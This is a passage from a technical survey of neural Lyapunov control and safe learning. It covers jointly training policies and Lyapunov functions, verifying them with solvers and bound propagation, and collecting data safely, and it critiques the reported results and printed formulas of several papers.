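Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, set out the loop that most later work follows. They assume known dynamics and continuous time, so v must satisfy v′(x) < 0 away from the target. Their loss is

average over sampled states x of [ max(0, −v(x)) + max(0, v′(x)) ] + v(0)²

The training loss is positive if the candidate Lyapunov function v is negative at a sample, rises there, or is not zero at the target. The rate of change v′(x) is the slope of v multiplied by f(x, π(x)), so it depends on the weights of both v and the policy π, and gradient descent adjusts them together.

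For the unstable system x′ = x + u with the policy u = −kx and the candidate v(x) = px², the time derivative of the candidate is v′(x) = 2p(1 − k)x². With p = 1 and k = 0.5, a sample at x = 1 contributes a loss of 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises k to 0.7 and lowers p to 0.9, which reduces the loss to 0.54. After two more steps, k exceeds 1, so the loss is zero and the policy stabilises the system.

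The same example has a useless solution. If p reaches zero before k reaches 1, v is zero everywhere and the loss is zero for any policy. A verifier will reject this v because it is not positive, but adding the rejected states to the samples doesn't help, since their loss is zero too. Later methods avoid this by requiring v to decrease by a minimum amount or by building v so that it cannot be flat.

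The loop itself has four steps.

1. The program starts from a linear quadratic regulator as the policy and a network with random weights as v.
2. It lowers the loss on the sampled states by gradient descent.
3. A solver searches the whole domain, except for a small ball around the target, for a state where v(x) ≤ 0 or v′(x) ≥ 0.
4. If the solver returns such a state, the program adds it to the samples and goes back to step 2. If the solver proves that there is none, the program stops.

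The certified region is then the largest level set of v that fits inside the domain.

### What the verifier does instead of a grid

A verifier bounds the decrease condition over whole boxes of states, rather than testing single points with a Lipschitz margin, and splits any box that fails.

Chang and colleagues use dReal to search for violating states. If dReal reports that there are none, that is correct, but because of its tolerance, a state it returns may be a false alarm. False alarms do no harm, because the state is just used as another training sample.

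Later methods use linear bound propagation, which is faster for neural networks. A network alternates between linear maps and activations, and the program encloses each activation between two straight lines over the range of its input. For example, when z is between −1 and 2, the ReLU max(z, 0) lies above the line z and below the line (2/3)(z + 1). The linear maps keep these bounds linear, so the program ends with a linear upper bound on the whole expression, and the maximum of that bound over a box is easy to compute.

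The advantage over plain interval arithmetic is that the bounds preserve information about where each term comes from. Suppose the network computes max(z, 0) − z. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of z as unrelated and gives a range of −2 to 3. The two lines give a lower bound of z − z = 0 and an upper bound of 2/3 − z/3, which is at most 1, so they recover the true range of 0 to 1.

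Bound propagation and dReal work from the networks' actual weights, so training can change both networks freely. The engineer doesn't have to fix the constant L_π in advance, as the 2017 algorithm required. But the number of boxes still grows steeply with the number of state components.

### The first results in continuous time

Chang and colleagues tested the loop on four simulated systems. For an inverted pendulum, learning took about 26 seconds and the solver took less than one. The Lyapunov conditions held on a disc of radius 6 in angle and velocity, apart from the excluded ball. They report regions of attraction three to six times as large as those of the linear quadratic regulator across the four systems. A two-link balancing robot, with four state components, needed more than an hour and a half of learning.

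For the two larger systems, the robot and a ducted fan with a six-component state, Chang and colleagues proved only a slightly relaxed version of the original conditions. They relaxed the conditions after training had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The loop showed that a neural v can certify a much larger region than a quadratic one, but because almost all the learned policies are linear, it has not yet shown that a neural policy helps.

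### From rates of change to time steps

In discrete time, the verifier has to bound v(f(x, π(x))), which nests the policy network inside the dynamics and the dynamics inside the network for v. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. Because the dynamics are not linear, the method divides the domain into boxes and encloses f between linear bounds on each. If the solver finds a violation that disappears with the true f, the method splits that box.

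Calling this solver after every update would be too slow, so Wu and colleagues search for violations by projected gradient descent. The program starts from random states, moves each one in the direction that worsens the condition, and clips it to the domain if it would leave. It calls the exact solver only after many such rounds. Without the gradient search, the method took more than 300 seconds instead of 8 on the pendulum, and succeeded in 80 percent of runs instead of 100. On a path-following vehicle, the success rate fell from 100 to 10 percent.

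The loss demands that v fall by at least a margin η:

max(0, v(f(x, π(x))) − v(x) + η)

A flat v now costs η at every sample, so the useless solution is no longer free.

Wu and colleagues measure a region of attraction by its area or volume in state space. On the pendulum, their average over runs was 61, against 14 for the linear quadratic regulator, 6 for a sum-of-squares method and 13 for Chang's method with a torque limit. On the vehicle, their average was 8 to 9, depending on the initial policy, against 1.8 for the best baseline. Part of this gap comes from the choice of domain. For the vehicle, they ran Chang's method on discs of radius 1.0 and 1.5, and even the larger disc has an area of only 7.1, so no region inside it could have matched their average. The baselines are also continuous-time methods, and a failed run counts as a region of size zero. Still, the comparison shows that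 the new loop can handle much larger domains in seconds.

Larger systems took far longer. A pendulum on a cart, whose state has four components, took up to 1.6 hours, and the resulting region had an average volume of 0.021 in a box of volume 16.

### Checking only inside the level set

In these methods, v had to fall throughout the domain, and the certified region was a level set within it. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, point out that this asks for too much and delivers too little. The domain may contain states from which no policy can bring the system back, and a failure there has no bearing on a smaller level set. They therefore require that every state x in a box B satisfy one of two conditions:

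v(x) ≥ c, or

v(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) v(x), with the next state in B

Here κ is a small positive number that sets how fast v must fall. The certified region consists of the states in B with v < c. The system cannot leave this region because each step from a state inside it lowers v and ends in B.

This region need not be a complete level set, since the edge of the box may cut it off. Yang and colleagues give the example x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), where x has two components, with v(x) = x₁² + x₂² on the square from −1 to 1. The largest level set inside the square is a disc, which covers 79 percent of it. Every state in the square moves towards the target and stays in the square, so the new condition certifies the whole square. Yang and colleagues also applied their condition to the pendulum and vehicle networks trained with Wu's code, and it certified larger regions without retraining.

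For a planar quadrotor with six state components, training failed under the old condition, and the gradient search kept finding violations. The new condition led to a policy that could be verified: α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on linear bound propagation, certified its region of attraction in 1.1 hours.

Yang and colleagues also handle controllers that do not observe the whole state. They train a third network, an observer, that estimates the state from sensor readings, and they add the estimation error to the state that the verifier covers. That state then has four components instead of two for a pendulum whose controller measures only the angle, and eight for a version of the quadrotor with six lidar beams. Verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor.

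### Why the region does not grow by itself

The training loss in Yang's method is

max(0, min( F(x) + c₀ H(x), c − v(x) ))

where F(x) is the amount by which v misses the required fall, H(x) is the amount by which the next state lies outside the box, and c₀ is a weight. The minimum gives gradient descent two ways to remove a violation, and it takes whichever is smaller. Let c = 1, and suppose the next state is in the box. A state with v = 0.2 that misses the fall by 0.05 has a loss of 0.05, so training improves the fall. A state with v = 0.9 that misses by 0.3 has a loss of only 0.1, and training raises v there until the state drops out of the level set.

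Training tends to exclude difficult states near the edge of the region. The level set can then shrink to almost nothing and still satisfy every condition, so each method needs an additional term that favors a larger region.

Chang and colleagues add the average of |x| − αv(x) to their loss, for a constant α. As printed, this term only pushes v upwards, because |x| does not depend on any weight. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead squares the difference between |x|² and a multiple of v, which pulls v towards a round bowl. This shape helps because the lowest value of v on the domain's edge limits the largest level set that fits inside. On a disc of radius 6, the largest level set of x₁² + 25x₂² is an ellipse covering 20 percent of the disc, while the largest level set of x₁² + x₂² covers all of it.

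In Lu's experiments, this term raised the average area of the region found by Lu's method on the pendulum from 4.2 to 31.3. On the vehicle, it left the area unchanged but raised the success rate from 56 to 97 percent. Too much weight on roundness lowered the success rate again, as expected when the system's true region is not round.

Yang and colleagues instead choose a set of states x_i that they want the region to include, and add the sum of

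max(0, v(x_i)/c − 1)

A chosen state adds no penalty once it lies inside the level set, but the designer still has to pick sensible states. The method also sets c above the lowest value of v on the edge of the box, so that the level set can extend past the edge, and enlarges the box gradually during training.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, remove that choice. They draw random states from the box and set a target for the share that should lie in the level set. When the share is below the target, they penalise every state outside the level set or very near its edge, in proportion to how far v(x) exceeds a value just below c. The printed formula has a sign error: it adds c to v(x), although the description requires subtracting it, and so would penalise even states deep inside the region. The target controls the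 region's size directly, but a higher target makes training harder.

### Training on the verifier's own bounds

Training can eliminate every violation that a gradient search finds and still leave networks that are slow to verify. Verification succeeds only if the verifier's upper bound on the violation is at most zero on every box, and this bound can be positive even when the violation is zero throughout the box. Shi and colleagues therefore minimise the bound, which is differentiable in the weights because linear bound propagation consists of differentiable steps.

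Such a bound would be far too loose over the whole domain, so the training set consists of boxes that together cover the domain. After each pass through the data, the program halves every box that still fails. It tries each component and splits along the one that reduces the loss most. A gradient search inside each box supplies a second loss term, which removes actual violations early in training. After training, the verifier α,β-CROWN starts from the resulting boxes.

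Shi and colleagues compared the final networks with those of the two earlier methods on the same systems. Each cell gives the volume of the certified region and the time needed to verify it.

| system | state components | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | share of the box certified by Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 53, 11 s | 239, 33 s | 505, 1.8 s | 88% |
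| vehicle on a path, wide steering limit | 2 | 14.4, 12 s | 18.3, 39 s | 20.8, 3.0 s | 58% |
| pendulum on a cart | 4 | 0.037, 2.2 min | – | 1.35, 2.7 s | 8% |
| planar quadrotor | 6 | – | 3.29, 1.1 h | 54.4, 49 s | 1.0% |
| planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | – | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.8 h | 0.1% |

The gains are real, but volume ratios make them look larger in high dimensions. For the lidar quadrotor, the volume grew 164-fold, which is a factor of 1.9 along each of the eight axes. For the quadrotor whose controller observes the full state, a 16-fold increase in volume is a factor of 1.6 per axis. The last column, computed from the printed volumes and box sizes, does not show how large the true region of attraction is, and that region may fill only a small part of the box. The figures for Wu's method come from networks that Yang and colleagues distributed, so they differ from the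 averages in Wu's own paper.

The pendulum result also depends on a strong motor. The motor's torque limit is 8.15 times gravity's largest torque, so it can bring the pendulum back from rest at any angle. With a limit only 2 percent above gravity's largest torque, Shi and colleagues still certified 458 of 576 units of area, but training took 11 minutes instead of 1.7.

Training on bounds doesn't remove the dependence on dimension. For the lidar quadrotor, the program trained for two hours and ended with 20 million boxes, of which 94 percent passed. Verifying the rest took another 2.7 billion boxes. A verifier that started from scratch instead of from the training boxes had not finished after 12 hours.

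### Functions that satisfy some conditions by design

Work from 2026 mostly builds more of the Lyapunov conditions into the network for v, as Richards and colleagues did for a fixed policy, so fewer conditions are left to train for and verify. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses v(x) = xᵀP(x)x, where P(x) = L(x)L(x)ᵀ and a network outputs the triangular matrix L(x). *PolarNet* (2026) describes a network whose only critical point is its minimum. In continuous time, any other critical point would violate the decrease condition under every policy, because the gradient of v, and therefore v′, would be zero there.

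In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) compare two such designs for discrete-time systems. An input-convex network is easy to handle because its level sets are convex, but it can't represent a non-convex region. A Polyak-Łojasiewicz network only has to grow steeply enough away from its minimum, so its level sets need not be convex, and it did better in their experiments. They also enlarge the certified region iteratively after training, without changing the weights. They test only a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, so their results don't show whether the designs help on systems where verification takes hours.

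*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) extends joint training to systems with a parameter that changes during operation, and makes both the policy and v depend on that parameter. The program first searches for a policy and a v that satisfy the older condition on the whole domain. It then switches to Yang's condition, which applies only inside a level set, and adds a loss term that enlarges that set.

### Carrying model error into the decrease condition

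All of these certificates apply to the equations given to the verifier. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, by Zhou and co-authors, addresses dynamics that have to be learned from measurements. Zhou and co-authors fit a network m to samples of f, train v and π on m, and require v to decrease by a larger margin to compensate for the difference between m and f.

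Suppose that every state-action pair in the domain lies within distance Δ of a sample, that m is wrong by at most e at the samples, and that f and m have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_m. Take any pair z and its nearest sample z₀. Between z₀ and z, the true dynamics change by at most L_f Δ and the learned ones by at most L_m Δ. So

|f(z) − m(z)| ≤ L_f Δ + e + L_m Δ

This error changes v′ by at most L_v times as much. If the verifier proves v′(x) < −b under the learned dynamics, with

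b = L_v (L_f Δ + e + L_m Δ)

then v′ is negative under the true dynamics as well. For systems that move in steps the same b works, because v at the next state changes by at most L_v times the model error. It takes the place of the Gaussian-process term L_v β_n σ_n(x) in the grid test of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

With L_f = L_m = 2, Δ = 0.01 and e = 0.01, the model error is at most 0.05, and L_v = 2 gives b = 0.1. The spacing of the samples accounts for 0.04 of the 0.05 error bound, and this part remains even if the network fits every sample perfectly. The sum L_f + L_m covers the worst case, in which the true and the learned dynamics change in opposite directions between two samples. A good fit makes this case unlikely, but the data don't rule it out.

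Placing a sample within 0.01 of every combination of angle, velocity and torque, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1, takes 27 million samples. Reducing the bound of 0.04 to 0.01 would multiply that number by 64. A Gaussian process learns more from each measurement through its kernel, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used only 50 to 100 measurements in their pendulum experiments.

The Gaussian process also handles noise better. If measurements of f can be off by 0.1, e must include that 0.1 no matter how many samples there are, whereas a Gaussian process averages the noise out. Zhou's b is also the same at every state, even where data are plentiful. But Zhou's bound holds with certainty and needs only valid Lipschitz constants, not a norm bound or the right kernel.

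A constant b also enlarges the hole around the target where the test fails. If the learned dynamics are x′ = −x and v(x) = x², then v′ = −2x², and with b = 0.1 the test fails wherever |x| is below 0.22. If the program replaces L_v with the slope of v at each state, 2|x|, the required fall also shrinks near the target, and the hole extends only to |x| = 0.05.

A verifier could also avoid L_v by treating the model error as an additional input that ranges over an interval, and checking the decrease for every value in that interval. This adds one dimension to split for each uncertain component.

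Researchers do not always compute b. Lu and colleagues, who also learn the dynamics with networks, note that finding b requires prior knowledge, and they set it to 0.1 on both of their main test systems. Their b is therefore a training margin and not a bound on the error. The method also needs samples from the whole domain before any policy is certified, including states from which the machine may never return. It therefore requires a simulator or some way of collecting the data safely, which the next section covers.

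### What can hide in the excluded ball

Chang and colleagues argue that disturbances as small as the excluded ball are physically insignificant and that the ball doesn't affect level sets outside it. But excluding the ball can let a false certificate go undetected.

With a policy that does nothing, the system x′ = x runs away from zero. Suppose the solver checks the domain |x| ≤ 2 except for the ball of radius 0.2 around zero. Let v be 10 − x² outside the ball, and let it drop steeply to 0 at the target inside it. Then v is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and v′ = −2x² is negative at every state the solver checks, so the solver finds no violation. The error appears only in the level sets. On the edge of the domain v is 6, and the states near the target with v below 6 all lie inside the ball, which the solver did not check.

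A program can exclude this case by requiring the certified level set to contain the whole ball, as Wu and colleagues assume. They also prove that, under the remaining conditions, the system enters the ball after finitely many steps, as with the hole in the grid test. It may leave again, but one step can take it only a limited distance, so v then stays below a constant times the ball's radius. With v(x) = x² on the states from −1 to 1, L_f = 2, and a policy that is exact at the target and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the constant is 4. A ball of radius 0.1 then guarantees only that v ends up below 0.4, which allows |x| up to 0.63. With a radius of 0.01, the limit on |x| is 0.2.

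Papers usually report the ball's size as a share of the domain, which makes it look harmless. For the cart-pole system, Wu and colleagues give it as 0.01 percent of the domain, but the ball's volume of 0.0016 is about 8 percent of the average certified region's volume of 0.021.

Lu and colleagues examined networks that had passed the check with an excluded ball. In some, the minimum of v was slightly away from the target, and trajectories converged to a point near the target instead. In others, v rose at states inside the ball. They also show one network that passed although it was not a Lyapunov function at all.

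A local proof near the target closes the gap, as it does for the hole in the grid. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to check the conditions for a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height, and an eigenvalue test for the states close to the target. The largest real part of the eigenvalues is −7.48, so the linearised system is stable, but without a bound on the nonlinear remainder the test doesn't cover the whole excluded region around the target. Yang and colleagues instead make the verifier prefer to split boxes at the target, where the bounds have to be tightest.

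### When the loop does not stop

Some methods that alternate between a learner and a verifier are proven to terminate. In *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017) search among polynomial functions, and each violating state rules out part of the remaining candidates. The loop in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, which assumes a fixed controller, ends after finitely many steps with either a valid function or a proof that the chosen class contains none. Both termination proofs rely on convex optimisation. When the Lyapunov function and the policy are both neural networks, the problem is not convex and gradient descent can get stuck, so failed training does not show whether a stabilising policy exists.

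How often joint learning fails depends heavily on the set-up. With a torque limit on the pendulum, Wu and colleagues found that Chang's method succeeded in 20 percent of runs and Zhou's in 30 percent, while their own always succeeded. Lu and colleagues varied the masses, lengths, speeds and random seeds to get 150 pendulum cases and 90 vehicle cases. On the pendulum, Chang's method succeeded in 55 percent of cases without the shaping term and 89 percent with it. Lu's method, also with the shaping term, succeeded in 99 percent. Lu and colleagues attribute the older methods' failures to the excluded ball and the many competing loss terms.

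The two success rates don't measure the same thing, however. Lu and colleagues check the decrease condition on a dense grid, with points 0.002 apart for the pendulum, and subtract no Lipschitz margin, so a success in their experiment is weaker evidence than a proof by dReal outside the ball. They also claim that v is positive by construction, but the printed formula doesn't guarantee this. The term meant to ensure it contains the square of the sum of the state's components, which is zero at (1, −1), for example. Using the sum of the components' squares instead would fix this.

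When verification fails, Shi and colleagues suggest continuing to train, because tighter bounds may make the networks verifiable. An engineer can also lower the level c or shrink the domain, which makes the certified region smaller but keeps the certificate sound. The starting policy matters too. Wu and colleagues got slightly larger regions for the vehicle when they started from a policy trained by reinforcement learning instead of a linear regulator.

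### How far to trust the verifier

The guarantee depends on the final check, so an error in the verifier's code can invalidate it. In 2023, Wu and colleagues reported the first automated method to produce a provably stable controller for a planar aircraft that takes off vertically. Yang and colleagues later found that the verification code had skipped parts of the domain, so the result for the aircraft is not a certificate. After they corrected the code, training no longer succeeded on this system. Shi and colleagues have since trained and verified a controller for the same aircraft. Its region of attraction has a volume of 47, and verification took 16 seconds. Yang and colleagues also mention reports of errors and reproducibility problems with Chang's method when the state has more than two components.

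In the first paper, Chang and colleagues write that the sum-of-squares function for the pendulum passed the solver's complete check, but they also plot trajectories that start inside its region and escape. These results conflict, because a trajectory cannot leave a level set on which v falls everywhere. Either the plotted region extends beyond the part the solver checked, or the simulation used different dynamics or a different controller.

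Such errors are easier to find here than in most learned systems, because the certificate can be checked separately from the training. Anyone who has the two networks, the equations and the level c can run a different verifier on them, which is how the skipped regions were found. Simulating trajectories from the edge of the region takes less computation. A single trajectory that escapes refutes the certificate, but simulation cannot prove it.

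## Can both keep changing while data are collected safely?

Joint training changes the Lyapunov function v and the policy together, but it needs the system's equations in advance. The 2017 algorithm learns the dynamics from measurements, but its growth guarantee, Theorem 4, assumes that v stays fixed. Combining the two requires replacing v while the machine is running, and each new certified region may then leave out states that the previous one contained.

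In two independent copies of the scalar system, each component moves from x to 0.5x + 0.5x³, and the true region is the square in which both components lie between −1 and 1. The program might first certify an ellipse that reaches 0.95 along the first axis and 0.4 along the second, and after more training certify one that reaches 0.8 and 0.9. The new ellipse has almost twice the area but leaves out the state (0.9, 0), which the old one contained.

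### Keeping every certificate

Safety does not require nested regions. A certificate consists of a function v_i, a policy π_i and a level c_i, and proves that V_i(c_i) is a region of attraction under π_i. It remains valid when the program trains new networks, so the program can store every triple it has certified and use all of them.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence intervals are correct together, and then the certificate for every stored triple is true. The failure probabilities therefore do not add up as more triples are stored. The program can also use the data to choose v_i and π_i, because the intervals hold for every choice.

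An exploratory action u at state x is safe if, for at least one stored triple,

v_i(h(x, u) + μ_n(x, u)) + L_i β_n σ_n(x, u) ≤ c_i

where L_i is the Lipschitz constant of v_i. The next state then certainly lies in V_i(c_i), up to the probability δ, and the learner can follow π_i from there. In the example, suppose an action leads to a state within 0.03 of (0.88, 0.05) in each component. All these states lie in the first ellipse, and some lie outside the second. A learner that had kept only the newer certificate would have to reject the action.

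When the learner observes the state exactly, an action is safe if all its possible next states lie in the union of the stored regions. Suppose a system with one state component has two certified regions, from −0.9 to 0.5 and from −0.5 to 0.9. An action that may lead anywhere between −0.7 and 0.7 is safe, although neither region contains the whole range, because the learner can observe the next state and then use a policy whose region contains it.

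Frequent switching can delay convergence. Let the next state equal the action, and let π₁(x) = (2x₂, 0) and π₂(x) = (0, 2x₁). Each policy brings the system to zero within two steps. Their certified regions are x₁² + 5x₂² ≤ 1 and 5x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, respectively. A learner that starts at (0, 0.1) and alternates between the policies, beginning with π₁, moves to (0.2, 0), then (0, 0.4), then (0.8, 0). The last state lies outside the second region, so the learner must use π₁ again, which takes the system to zero. The system never leaves the union of the two regions, but it is sure to converge only once the learner settles on one policy.

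Later data can also improve an old triple. The intervals have narrowed since the program certified it, so checking the same v_i and π_i again may allow a larger c_i without any training. But if a new interval contradicts an earlier one, all the triples are in doubt, including the oldest.

### What happens to the growth guarantee

Theorem 4 compares the learner with a hypothetical one that always finds the best admissible policy for the given v. Once v can change, the set used for this comparison is no longer defined. One could define a new set using the best function in some class, but reaching it would require an exact search over both functions and policies, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

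The old proof's limit on how much n measurements can reveal still holds, because it does not involve v. Suppose the learner measures only where the interval for the next state is at least ε wide, as in the repair of the 2017 bound. With one state component, ε = 0.1 and the earlier values (σ = 0.1, γ_n = 10 and a multiplier of 2.5), it stops after at most about 11,000 measurements, however many functions the program has tried by then. Its model of the dynamics is then accurate to within ε wherever it is allowed to go. But the program may fail to find a v and a π that use this accuracy to certify a larger region, and then the learner stops early, with no sign that a larger region was possible.

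### Recent methods that learn while staying safe

Four recent methods for collecting data on a system with unknown dynamics avoid the problem of a changing Lyapunov function. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses no Lyapunov function. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) keeps a quadratic one fixed. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) starts from a given barrier function, and *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) certifies control signals instead of states. None of the four papers proves convergence to a target.

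| method | claimed guarantee | needed at the start | where it checks safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Zheng and Li | the system never breaks a constraint | a model good enough to give a non-empty safe set | on a finite grid of states and actions |
| Tonini and colleagues | constraints hold with a chosen probability | a linear model, its regulator and a start in the certified set | at the current state, in every step |
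| Capone and colleagues | the system stays in a given set with a chosen probability | a valid barrier function and a start well inside its set | at the current state, with a theorem for the continuous space |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | at each time, the state is safe with a chosen probability | a known safe control that ends where a reset is possible | over control parameters and time |

### Alternating between the model and the safe set

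Yang, Zheng and Li use an uncertain model that gives all the next states still possible for each state-action pair. A feasible zone is a set of pairs whose states satisfy the constraints and whose possible next states all appear in the zone. Any union of feasible zones is also a feasible zone, so there is a largest one. This corresponds to keeping every stored region. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration, repeats two steps.

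1. The program computes the largest feasible zone under the current model. For each pair it finds the smallest number of steps in which the worst possible next states could force a violation, assuming the best actions. The zone contains the pairs for which this number is infinite.
2. The learner measures every pair in the zone, and the program deletes next states that have become impossible. If the Lipschitz constant is 2 and a measured pair leads to x′, a pair at distance 1 must lead to a state within 2 of x′.

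New data can only remove possibilities from the model, so a zone that was feasible stays feasible, and Yang, Zheng and Li prove that the zones never shrink. The process ends when neither the zone nor the model changes, which they call the equilibrium of safe exploration. The final zone can be smaller than the largest feasible zone under the true dynamics, because the Lipschitz constant only partly constrains the dynamics at state-action pairs outside the zone.

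Deleting every impossible next state is NP-hard, so the program deletes a next state only if it conflicts with every remaining possibility at some other pair. This keeps the result safe but may leave the zone too small.

Tests on three simulated systems compared the final region with the largest one that a program could find using the true equations.

| system | state-action pairs | rounds | share of the largest zone |
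|---|---|---|---|
| double integrator (position and velocity) | 6,355 | 8 | 100% |
| pendulum | 3,087 | 14 | 52% |
| unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 35,805 | 10 | 96% |

This baseline is more informative than most in this field because it shows how much of the achievable set is missing. The results depend heavily on the settings, and a modest amount of extra caution can stop exploration almost at once. For the double integrator, the true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. The method still found the whole zone with an assumed value of 1.90, but only 1 percent of it with 2.00. For the pendulum, raising the radius of the initial uncertainty from 3 to 4 grid units cut the share found from 52 to 10 percent.

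The experiments also gave the learner a lot of information. Its initial sets of possible next states were balls centred on the true next state, and in two of the three systems it knew the exact dynamics near the origin. Yang, Zheng and Li also assume that one can start the system in any state and that measurements have no noise. According to the printed equation, gravity pulls the pendulum back to the origin, so it hangs down and is easier to keep safe than an upright one. Since all states are grid points and the pendulum's motion is rounded to the grid, the result proves nothing about states between grid points.

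### A fixed Lyapunov function and a running controller

Tonini and colleagues assume a known linear model and learn the remaining nonlinear part with a Gaussian process. Their v is the linear regulator's quadratic function. At every step, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the regulator's that still makes v fall for every model error within the confidence interval. The certified set contains the states where such an action exists, and it grows as the uncertainty falls.

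They claim stability in their abstract, but in the theorem they claim only that the state stays in the certified set and obeys the constraints, and they only sketch the proof. They argue that because v decreases, the next state remains in a level set. But the certified set is not a level set, so an action may lower v and still lead to a state where no certified action exists. This is why Berkenkamp and colleagues require the decrease at every state of V(c).

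The condition also includes a fixed positive margin to cover the error from discrete time steps. As with the grid margin, no action can satisfy the condition close to the target, where v is smaller than the margin. If v kept falling as the theorem assumes, the system would soon enter this region and so leave the certified set. The optimisation has a slack variable that lets it violate the condition for a penalty, so the controller keeps running there, but without a certificate.

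In a simulated system with two state components, the certified set grew by 27.7 percent over 12 rounds, while the number of measurements rose from 100 to 3,400. The set shrank in some rounds, including the second and, slightly, the twelfth. The system violated no constraints, but a run without violations doesn't show that the certificates were right. In the first three rounds, the model's nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value at only 37 percent of the test points, so the certificates had no sound basis at that stage.

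The other test was a simulated plant with three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45 and 87 percent. Over five rounds and about 2,000 seconds, the method kept all levels within this range. The baseline, the same kind of linear regulator without the safety layer, let one level drop to 44.8 percent when its target was 45.2. This violation was small, and the baseline did not account for the limits. Tonini and colleagues did not compare their method with any other safe-learning method. An exact Gaussian process took 66.5 seconds per query on this plant, which is measured every second. An approximation took about 0.03 seconds, but its intervals for the second tank covered only about 83 percent of the test points.

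### Exploring when no certified action is left

The methods so far allow an action only if they can certify the result. Capone and colleagues consider a learner that has so little information about the dynamics that it may have no certified action and no backup policy. It does have a barrier function h (earlier sections used h for the prior model), which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. They assume that at every state some action keeps h from falling too fast, with a margin ε to spare, but that action is unknown to the learner.

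The Gaussian process gives an interval for the rate of change of h under each action. If the lower end is high enough for at least one action, the controller takes whichever of these is closest to the action it would prefer. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest upper end for a short time Δt, measures the result and updates the model. Suppose h may fall at a rate of at most 0.1, and the interval for that action runs from −0.5 to 0.4, so the action may be good enough but isn't guaranteed to be. A measurement either shows that it is good enough or lowers its upper end, so that another action becomes more promising.

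Each such measurement happens where the interval is wide, and the data can contain only a limited number of wide intervals. After at most N measurements, a certified action therefore exists everywhere in the safe set. The system moves at a limited speed, so it can't reach the boundary before then if Δt is short enough. The theorem prints this condition with the inequality reversed, demanding a large Δt, but the proof needs

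Δt < ε / (2 L_α L_h L_x N)

where L_x bounds the speed of the state, L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h, and L_α is that of the function that sets how fast h may fall. If ε and the three constants are all 1 and N is 1,000, Δt must be below half a millisecond.

Capone and colleagues tested this in simulation on a car following another car and on a quadrotor, with Δt = 10 microseconds. The car needed about 6 seconds of intermittent exploration to collect enough data, and the quadrotor about 2. In 100 runs per setting from different starting states, their method failed less often than one that explored with random actions, but both failed at low sampling rates. A real controller would have to update a Gaussian process and search all actions within those 10 microseconds, which is very demanding.

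The barrier function is also a strong assumption. To know that some action always keeps the system in the set, an engineer needs to know roughly what the actuators can do. Because the barrier function is given, the method does not enlarge the safe set, and the data only make that set usable. Capone and colleagues suggest starting with a small set that is easy to control and expanding it later, but they do not test this.

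The confidence multiplier here and in the method of Tonini and colleagues needs the same correction as the 2017 formula. For one state component and the values from the first section, their formula gives 1.5, while the corrected bound is 6.1.

### Systems with random disturbances

Brogat-Motte and colleagues study systems subject to continuous random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent air. The learner chooses among control signals described by a few parameters, for example a sequence of directions. It runs a signal many times and learns how the states are distributed at each moment. From this it estimates how likely the state is to be safe and how likely the run is to end where a reset is possible. Among the signals whose lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough, it then picks the one it is most uncertain about.

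The safety requirement applies to each moment separately. With a 90 percent threshold, the state must be safe with probability 0.9 at every time. If a run is divided into ten intervals and a different tenth of the runs is outside the safe region in each, the requirement holds at every moment, but every run leaves the region once. A Lyapunov certificate, by contrast, covers the entire trajectory.

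They prove that exploration stops after a bounded number of signals, with an accurate model of all signals classified as safe, but they do not analyse how large that set becomes. For four state components and dynamics of smoothness order 7, the proof requires the number of runs per signal to grow roughly as N^1.8, where N is the number of signals tried. For 1,000 signals, that is about 250,000 runs per signal, up to an unknown constant. In the experiment, on a simulated vehicle moving in a plane, they estimated the probabilities from 200 runs.

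With a threshold of 90 percent for both probabilities, the mean squared error of the predicted safety over 1,000 signals was 0.70, compared with 0.002 when the learner could explore without restriction. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.70 means that the model was wrong about most signals. These errors are mostly cautious, because the regression returns to zero far from its data, which means it predicts that signals there are unsafe. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave comparisons with other safe-learning methods to future work.

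### All three in one loop

None of the four methods learns a Lyapunov function. The 2017 pendulum program of Berkenkamp and colleagues comes closer to a full loop because it recomputes v in every round, but it does not keep its earlier certificates. Richards and colleagues only proposed adding their neural v to that loop.

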